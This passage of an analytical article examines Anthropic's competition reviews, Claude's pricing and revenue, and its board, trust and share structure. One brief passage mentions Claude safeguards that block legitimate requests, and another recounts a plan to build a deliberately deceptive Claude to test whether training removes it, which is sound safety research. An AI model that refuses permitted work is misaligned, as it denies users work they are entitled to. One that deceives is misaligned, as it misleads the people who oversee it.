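The Amazon case, decided in September 2024, failed on the second condition. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was well below £70 million, so its UK turnover was too low to meet the turnover test. The CMA also found no product for which the two companies together accounted for a quarter of supply. It therefore didn't decide whether Amazon had material influence, though it said that dependence on a supplier of compute can create such influence, and that Amazon's right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues could contribute to it.

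That November, the CMA found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the first condition, because Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), named after Google's parent company, considered Google's shareholding, its right to be consulted, and its role as a source of compute, sales and funding. The CMA also read many of the companies' internal documents. Google had no votes and no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. The CMA left open whether the two companies together met the 25 per cent test.

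The Google decision is the better evidence that Anthropic kept its independence, because the CMA examined the question. But it describes the relationship in 2024, before Anthropic promised Google more than $100 billion. The published version also leaves out some of Google's rights and the size of its stake. The New York Times later obtained court documents that gave the stake as 14 per cent. A new deal would probably meet the turnover test easily. Parliament has since raised the threshold to £100 million of UK turnover, but that is well under 1 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue.

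### The American reviews

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff studied the market but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, said such partnerships can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. Tech Monitor reports that the staff were concerned about contract terms and technical barriers that make it hard to change suppliers.

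Anthropic's later history doesn't fit the worry about lock-in very well. It has kept adding suppliers since the study, though the new contracts tie it to several companies at once. The worry about access to compute looks stronger, given what Anthropic told investors about cloud companies holding back capacity. Nobody has shown publicly that Amazon or Google misused information from Anthropic, but both develop competing models and so have an obvious reason to want that information.

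Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak partly dissented from the report. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later.

The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up one of the partnerships. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The department and a group of states then proposed that he make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. They feared that Google could use these stakes to control products that might replace search.

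Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. The FTX estate had sold a large stake in 2024 at close to the market price, which weakens this argument. But Google's stake was bigger, and a forced sale would also have stopped an important supplier from investing in Anthropic again. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments. Mehta's remedies decision that September left Google's stake in place.

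In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a new demand for information, but this one covers consumer protection, privacy and product safety, not competition.

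## Claude as a business

Anthropic pays for its compute partly by selling access to Claude, and it charges most customers by how much they use. Metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 per cent of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

### How Claude earns money

Developers connect their software to Claude through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each token that Claude reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 1.4 cents. Anthropic gives discounts for text that Claude has recently read and for batches of work that can wait.

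Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a limited amount of use. Claude Pro costs $20, and Max, which has higher limits, costs $100 or $200. Enterprise customers pay at least $20 a month for each employee, plus API rates for what those employees use, so a large company's bill still depends mostly on usage. Some companies also reserve capacity at a fixed rate, according to the investor site inter.capital.

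Cloud companies also resell Claude. Amazon and Google handled $2.16 billion of Claude sales in 2025, or 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They can also see what Anthropic charges.

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as an expense. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* objects that this inflates Anthropic's revenue compared with rivals that count only what they keep. Subtracting the $351 million of fees would have cut 2025 revenue by only about 8 per cent, from $4.585 billion to $4.23 billion.

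### Why businesses matter more than consumers

ChatGPT was already famous when Anthropic released Claude. More than two years later, in May 2025, Claude had about 2 per cent of ChatGPT's consumer traffic, according to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. The analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

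Most consumers also pay nothing. Only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in 2025, according to *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* in Tom's Hardware, and the rest still use compute. Advertising could cover the cost of serving them, and OpenAI has begun testing it, but Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of ads. A business, however, can justify a large bill if Claude saves its employees enough time.

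Businesses supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue by October 2025, according to Inc. Russia. A year later, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and together they provided 74 per cent of revenue. Around 250 of them had spent $10 million or more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Existing customers have increased their spending quickly. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent in September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now spend about $900, even counting those who cut back or left. In June, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies for investors, had conservatively estimated the figure at 140 per cent.

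### Releases and falling prices

Anthropic sells models in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus. Fable and Mythos are a single model, more capable than those three, released with different safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. The table lists the releases that mattered most commercially. Prices are per million tokens read.

| Date | Release | What changed commercially |
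|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude | First paid access through the API |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | First public chatbot website, in the US and Britain |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Three sizes at three prices |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A mid-priced model that attracted many programmers |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Arrived with a preview of Claude Code |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Claude Code became generally available |
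| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Opus price fell from $15 to $5 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | First general release of a Mythos-class model |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Close to Opus 4.8 in performance at a lower price |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Typical Fable work became about 25 per cent cheaper |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Priced at $4 and $2 |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | About 75 per cent cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5 |
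| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable price fell from $10 to $8 |

The cost of using Claude depends on how many tokens a model splits the text into, as well as the price per token. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for jobs of up to 100,000 tokens, and half as much beyond that. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new model split a long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did, which he called a hidden price increase.

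Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read for Opus 4 in 2025, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5, so it now has to sell nearly four times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argues in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the company's revenue can still grow if usage rises faster than prices fall.

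### Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent, a program that lets the model take actions as well as answer questions. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it works roughly like this:

1. The program sends Claude the task and a list of available tools, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. Claude asks to use one of them, perhaps to open the file where the bug seems to be.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.
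4. Claude reads the conversation again and asks for another action, such as changing a line or running the tests.
5. They repeat this until the tests pass or Claude gets stuck. The programmer then reviews the changes.

Rereading the conversation at each step uses a lot of tokens. If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the task takes 40 steps, Claude reads

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4.1 million tokens.

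That would cost $16.40 at the full Opus 5.5 price, more than a thousand times as much as the single question above. The discount for recently read text makes the actual bill much smaller, but a programmer who gives Claude tasks all day still uses far more tokens than someone who asks a few questions.

Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at more than $500 million when it announced its September 2025 funding round. The figure was nearly $1 billion in October and passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*. That was about 18 per cent of the company's $14 billion total. Programming's share of the business is larger, because other companies' coding products also run on Claude.

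In December 2025 Anthropic bought the developer-tools company Bun, its first acquisition, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Bun makes software that runs JavaScript programs. Anthropic already used that software to package and run Claude Code, so the purchase gave it control over something its fastest-growing product depended on.

Anthropic also competes with some of its customers. Cursor, an AI code editor, buys Claude by the token while Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same programmers. Cursor has responded by building its own model, Composer 2.5, from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which reviews contracts for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

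Anthropic can cut customers off, too. In June 2025 it sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding product. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company hasn't named them, so outsiders can't tell how many sell coding products. It is probably becoming less dependent on them. They supplied about 21 per cent of third-quarter revenue, which implies about 29 per cent in the first half of the year if they were the same five throughout.

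### Revenue and losses

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023. The table shows its later results, from the company's filings as reported by Sacra, Financial Express and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Auditors check annual accounts but normally not quarterly figures. The first-quarter losses are the half-year losses minus the second-quarter losses.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
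|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | −$8.06 billion | $41.9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | −$1.67 billion | $14.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | +$974 million | $66.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | −$567 million | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. In 2025 the company was projecting only about $15.2 billion for all of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*.

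The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. The net loss also includes financial items, and most of the loss comes from convertible notes.

Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 1 per cent of the company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, that 1 per cent is worth $3 billion. Accounting rules count this convertible loan as a debt, so Anthropic has to record the $2 billion increase in what it owes on paper as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

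These charges came to $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. They reached $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 91 per cent of the $104 billion net loss. The operating loss was only $1.26 billion. The remaining $8.5 billion or so also falls outside the operating result, as items such as interest and tax do.

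*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) calls the charge for the first half of 2026 "one-time", but Anthropic has recorded such a charge every year since 2023. The charges should largely disappear once investors have exchanged their notes for shares. They reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic could have issued ordinary shares with much the same effect and no reported loss.

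The third-quarter operating loss included about $2 billion for matching donations to charity, most likely in shares. Without that expense, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, despite buying expensive short-term compute that quarter. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same period a year earlier.

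A more serious worry is that growth slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have cut back because of the cost. Mowshowitz puts more weight on customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October, which, if correct, supports Mowshowitz's view.

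### Run-rate and booked revenue

Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it booked only $4.585 billion of revenue that year. Both figures can be right. The run-rate reflects only the latest sales, often those of a single month. Booked revenue is what the company actually earned over the whole year, which equals the average run-rate:

$R = \int_0^1 r(t)\,dt$

where $r(t)$ is the run-rate at time $t$, measured in years from the start of the year. The more quickly a company grows, the further its latest run-rate is above this average.

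The revenue Anthropic booked in 2025 provides a rough check on the run-rates it reported that year. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* put the run-rate at about $1 billion at the start of the year, $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May. It then rose to about $5 billion in August, $7 billion in October and $9 billion in December. Drawing straight lines between these points gives revenue of about $4.3 billion for the year, slightly less than Anthropic booked, so the run-rates don't seem to have been inflated.

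The 2026 run-rates are also consistent with quarterly revenue. Second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, multiplied by four, is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run-rate reported in May. The same calculation for the third quarter gives about $68 billion, compared with a run-rate that had topped $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is harder because the two companies calculate annualised revenue differently, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17B last quarter* (2026) notes.

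An accurate run-rate doesn't guarantee next year's revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had yet to record, about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter pace. Rolfes describes Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that weaker demand would put heavy pressure on margins.

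### Does safety sell?

If customers choose Claude because it is safer, as the founders hoped, Anthropic's rivals have a reason to copy it. The investor site inter.capital claims that Anthropic's governance and safety research win customers in regulated industries, but offers no evidence.

In 2025 Anthropic charged 12 times as much per input token for Opus 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and Tom's Hardware suggested that Anthropic's image of safety and professionalism might explain the difference. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Fable 5.2 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by November 2026. By then, Haiku 5.5 also matched the price of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna for all but long jobs. Anthropic was still promoting itself as the safety-minded company, so its safety image probably hadn't kept its earlier prices high. A lead in coding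 that rivals later narrowed is a better explanation.

The Tech Portal put Claude's share of business use in 2025 at 32 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's 25 per cent, and its share of coding at 42 per cent. It attributed Claude's lead to its strength in coding, but also mentioned customers in industries with strict compliance rules. The figures match those in a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

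Many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists the accounting firm PwC among OpenAI's major customers, and PwC also uses Claude. A company that thought only Anthropic was safe enough wouldn't also buy from OpenAI.

Customers want some kinds of safety. A company that lets Claude edit its files needs it to follow instructions and not delete anything important. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that the model misbehaved less than its predecessor and was safer to use as an agent. But safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect other people, while customers put up with the false alarms. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic advertised safeguards that were as strong as before but blocked fewer legitimate requests.

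Customers have also pushed back against Anthropic's rules, including its requirement to keep business customers' data for 30 days. Mowshowitz lists data retention among Fable's problems. Anthropic dropped the requirement because of customer complaints, which it described as "a lot of feedback". Under the replacement, companies control how they store and monitor their data, and Anthropic's staff don't review it. This may protect the public just as well.

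Rivals therefore have a commercial reason to copy safety features that protect the customer, but much less reason to copy those that mainly protect everyone else. Enforcing rules that mainly protect others can directly reduce Anthropic's revenue. The company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its terms. According to Mint, these customers probably included other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

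## The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the staff

When a safety rule costs Anthropic money, its directors have the final say on whether to keep it. Shareholders normally choose a company's directors, and most shareholders want profit. Anthropic's founders therefore planned to have people with no stake in the company choose most of its board. They included an early version of this plan in the documents for the first funding round in 2021, and the company announced the finished version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023.

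### The design of 2023

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a type that Delaware law permits. Its trustees must pursue an aim rather than look after property for particular people, as most trustees do. They must use their powers to make Anthropic strike the balance that public benefit law already requires of its directors. The design calls for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and serve one-year terms.

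The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which earns its holder almost nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. The trust was to start with one seat on a board of five, then gain a second and a third, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped design the trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who obtained the company's charter, gives the timetable in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The third seat was due by 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

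Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse to hand over customers' secrets or to do work that would cost far more than it was worth to the trust. The trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions.

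The lawyers gave Anthropic three ways to change the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without asking the trustees.

The lawyers call the last of these a "failsafe" for stockholders. The majority it requires grows over time, on the theory that Anthropic would have less need to experiment as its technology became more dangerous. Stein-Perlman found that the charter also required 75 per cent of the board to approve any change to the trust's rights. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could block a change.

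He was less reassured by the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic hadn't published. The agreement lets the company and some large stockholders sue the trust to enforce it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he had worried that the agreement would make it obvious that the trust had no real power. Someone he consulted told him later that such enforcement clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules.

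### Trustees and directors

Nine people have served as trustees:

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | September 2023 | By July 2026 |
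| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | After Bernanke joined |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist, former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

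The trustees were slow to replace members who left. Matheny left first, then Christiano left to work for the US government's new AI Safety Institute, which left the trustees two short. Nobody joined until Fontaine did in June 2025.

Asianet Newsable reported that Cuéllar was still a trustee when Bernanke arrived. A later count by Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, includes only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. Public accounts of the trust don't establish why Cuéllar left, or whether he later took an executive job at Anthropic. The published rules bar trustees from having a financial stake in the company but not from taking a paid job there afterwards, so a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason not to annoy management.

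Stubbs joined on 21 October, according to CNA, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. By Kingston's count, that made four trustees out of five.

The trust also took its time in choosing directors. This table covers the people known to have sat on the board since the trust began:

| Director | Background | Joined | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 2021 | Stockholders |
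| Daniela Amodei (chair) | President | 2021 | Stockholders, or possibly the trust |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism | Before the trust; left May 2024 | Not the trust |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital | 2023 | Investors |
| Jay Kreps | Confluent, a data company | May 2024; left May 2026 | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | The trust |
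| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | The trust |

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. The trust had been entitled to that majority for about 17 months. The board then had seven members, so a majority required one more director besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston first thought this was Liddell, but Anthropic hadn't credited the trust with appointing him, as it had with Kreps and Hastings. After hearing from Stein-Perlman, Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

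If he is right, the trust had picked only three of the seven directors from outside the company, and its fourth director was the chief executive's sister. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Kreps resigned on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement, leaving six directors, three of them chosen by the trust on either count.

At the listing, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit points out that this is a majority of the authorised seats, so the trust can lose its majority of sitting directors if it leaves one of its seats empty. Hastings is the lead independent director. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and neither is an AI researcher. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations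 but exempt companies that one party controls. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

### Five classes of share

Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted. All seven founders together have roughly 13 per cent of the existing shares. In an ordinary listing they could have lost any stockholder vote, so Anthropic separated votes from ownership:

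| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and most investors | One per share, 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
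| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer. By Mowshowitz's reading, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

The founders' 50.1 per cent of the voting rights doesn't shrink if Anthropic issues more shares or the founders sell theirs. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that no public company had used quite this structure before, and that the founders' and the trust's interests might differ from those of other shareholders.

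The founders' control ends if too many of them leave. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a 450-day transition begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. If five founders left on the same day, the other two would keep control for up to 540 days.

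After that, the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Many companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

### If public shareholders want to reverse a safety delay

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six months of testing. A rival takes some of Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic's shares fall by a third. Public shareholders now want the model released.

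If Class A shareholders force a vote, they lose by at least 50.1 per cent to 49.9. They have no vote on the four directors the trust elects, and Founder LLC can outvote them on the other three. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have the same problem. Large holders could sue, but they would almost certainly lose under public benefit law.

The shareholders can still try to persuade the founders. Any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes, and could replace the three directors it elects. The three new directors would then need one of the trust's directors to vote with them before the board could release the model.

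Shareholders can also sell their shares. Anthropic's staff have much of their wealth in the company's shares, and it may need to issue more shares to pay for compute, so it can't ignore a falling price forever. In the short run, though, the founders and the trust could keep the delay in place however unpopular it was. This is the strongest part of the design if the founders and the trust agree.

### If the trust opposes a release the founders want

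If management plans to release a model next week that the trustees think is too dangerous, the trustees can ask for the test results and tell the company what they think. They can't veto the release or dismiss Dario Amodei themselves.

Their four directors can do both if they vote together, since they would outvote the other three. If one of them sides with management, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could remove that director and elect someone else, but first they would have to find someone willing to serve. A company can release a model in a day, so the trust would need either early warning and a replacement ready, or directors already prepared to vote against a release.

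Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees back them. This seems to be the most important power that Class E gives the staff. He also expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the investors' power to abolish the trust a "kill switch" and said the arrangement was workable because of it, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, had studied a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Several American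 states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Fried argues that if trustees know investors can remove them, they will push the company in the direction the trustees prefer without going too far.

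But Fried was speaking in June 2026, before the founders' special share became public. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and the staff now control the switch, and the trustees have to worry about upsetting the people they are supposed to oversee. Investors lost a protection too, since they can't easily form a large majority against holders of 50.1 per cent of the vote.

If the listing charter kept the rule that 75 per cent of the board must approve changes to the trust, any two of the trust's directors could block a change. If the rule applied to the changes made for the listing, some of the trust's directors must have voted for them.

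### Whether the trust has ever overruled management

Nobody has publicly described a case in which the trust forced Anthropic to do something its managers opposed. Stein-Perlman wrote that the whole point of the trust is to act against people with enormous incentives, and that OpenAI had shown that power on paper can mean little. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

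The list of trustees partly supports him. Stein-Perlman considered Matheny and Christiano the trust's two AI safety experts, and both had left within eight months. Kingston thinks that the later trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but that the risk of losing control of AI gets less attention. He does note that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

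Anthropic answers that it never meant the trust to intervene often. In 2023 it wrote that it didn't expect the trustees to get involved in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to deal with extreme cases, for example by making sure managers had good reason to test for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. CNA says the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, and advice can change a decision without the trustees overruling anyone.

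This is a fair answer, but a trust with no real power would have the same public record. Anthropic could help settle the question by describing, even a few years afterward, a decision that the trustees changed.

The company has also reassured investors that the trust wouldn't be too disruptive. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Dario Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made such an event much harder. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, argued from that experience that companies under this much pressure to make money can't reliably regulate themselves, and that governments have to step in.

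### What the staff can do

OpenAI's staff had no special votes in 2023, but they helped defeat its board when nearly all 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back. Anthropic also needs its engineers to train and run Claude, so they could stop a reckless release or help the founders push one through.

Most of Anthropic's staff haven't been there long. The company had just over 800 employees in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and about 5,300 by September 2026. Even if nobody had left in between, roughly 85 per cent of the September 2026 staff had joined when the company was already worth more than $60 billion. They may care about the mission as much as the first 50 employees did, but many also had an obvious financial reason to join.

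A reporter who visited Anthropic in 2023 found that it still resembled a research group. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a meeting led by Jared Kaplan, where Evan Hubinger presents a plan to build a deceptive version of Claude and see whether ordinary training would fix it. Kaplan warns him not to assume that the training will fail. Hubinger agrees, but points out that if the deception disappears, they may not have tried hard enough to create it.

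Anthropic still tells investors that its culture is "low-ego" and "truth-seeking", and that its mission helps it hire. It also warns them that rapid growth, competition or the loss of senior people could erode that culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. All seven founders have stayed, while most of OpenAI's have left.

The best-known safety researcher to join from OpenAI is Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic that month. He went on to lead its alignment science, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August 2024 but left after about six months. Many other senior recruits came from consumer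 and software companies, including Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe.

Leike's move suggests that a reputation for safety attracts people, as the race to the top requires. But it also left OpenAI with fewer people pressing for caution. If Anthropic hires the industry's most worried researchers and its rivals don't change, the least careful developer may become more dangerous.

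### Effective altruism and the founders' money

Effective altruism had a strong presence in Anthropic's early governance. Robinson ran part of Effective Ventures, Muehlhauser worked for one of the movement's main funders, and Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined the staff in 2025. Robinson and Muehlhauser have since left, and the newer trustees come from the Federal Reserve, Harvard and foreign policy circles in Washington. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

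The movement still has a large financial interest in the company. Dustin Moskovitz, its best-known donor, has moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, a stake that could have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from it. Even so, charities that work on AI risk may have more to spend if Anthropic does well, which could make some of them reluctant to criticise it.

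The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Their listed holdings, including some options and share awards, were about 1.7 billion shares, worth roughly $165 billion at the end of the first day of trading. If they keep their word, about $132 billion will go to good causes and each founder will keep an average of $4.7 billion. They can do this without giving up control because their votes don't depend on how many shares they own.

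The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for what the founders do, but they still have an interest in a high share price, since people who plan to fund good causes want more money to do it with. Employees who have pledged shares are in the same position. The company has matched some of their gifts and plans to commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which won't have votes.

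### Speaking out and leaving

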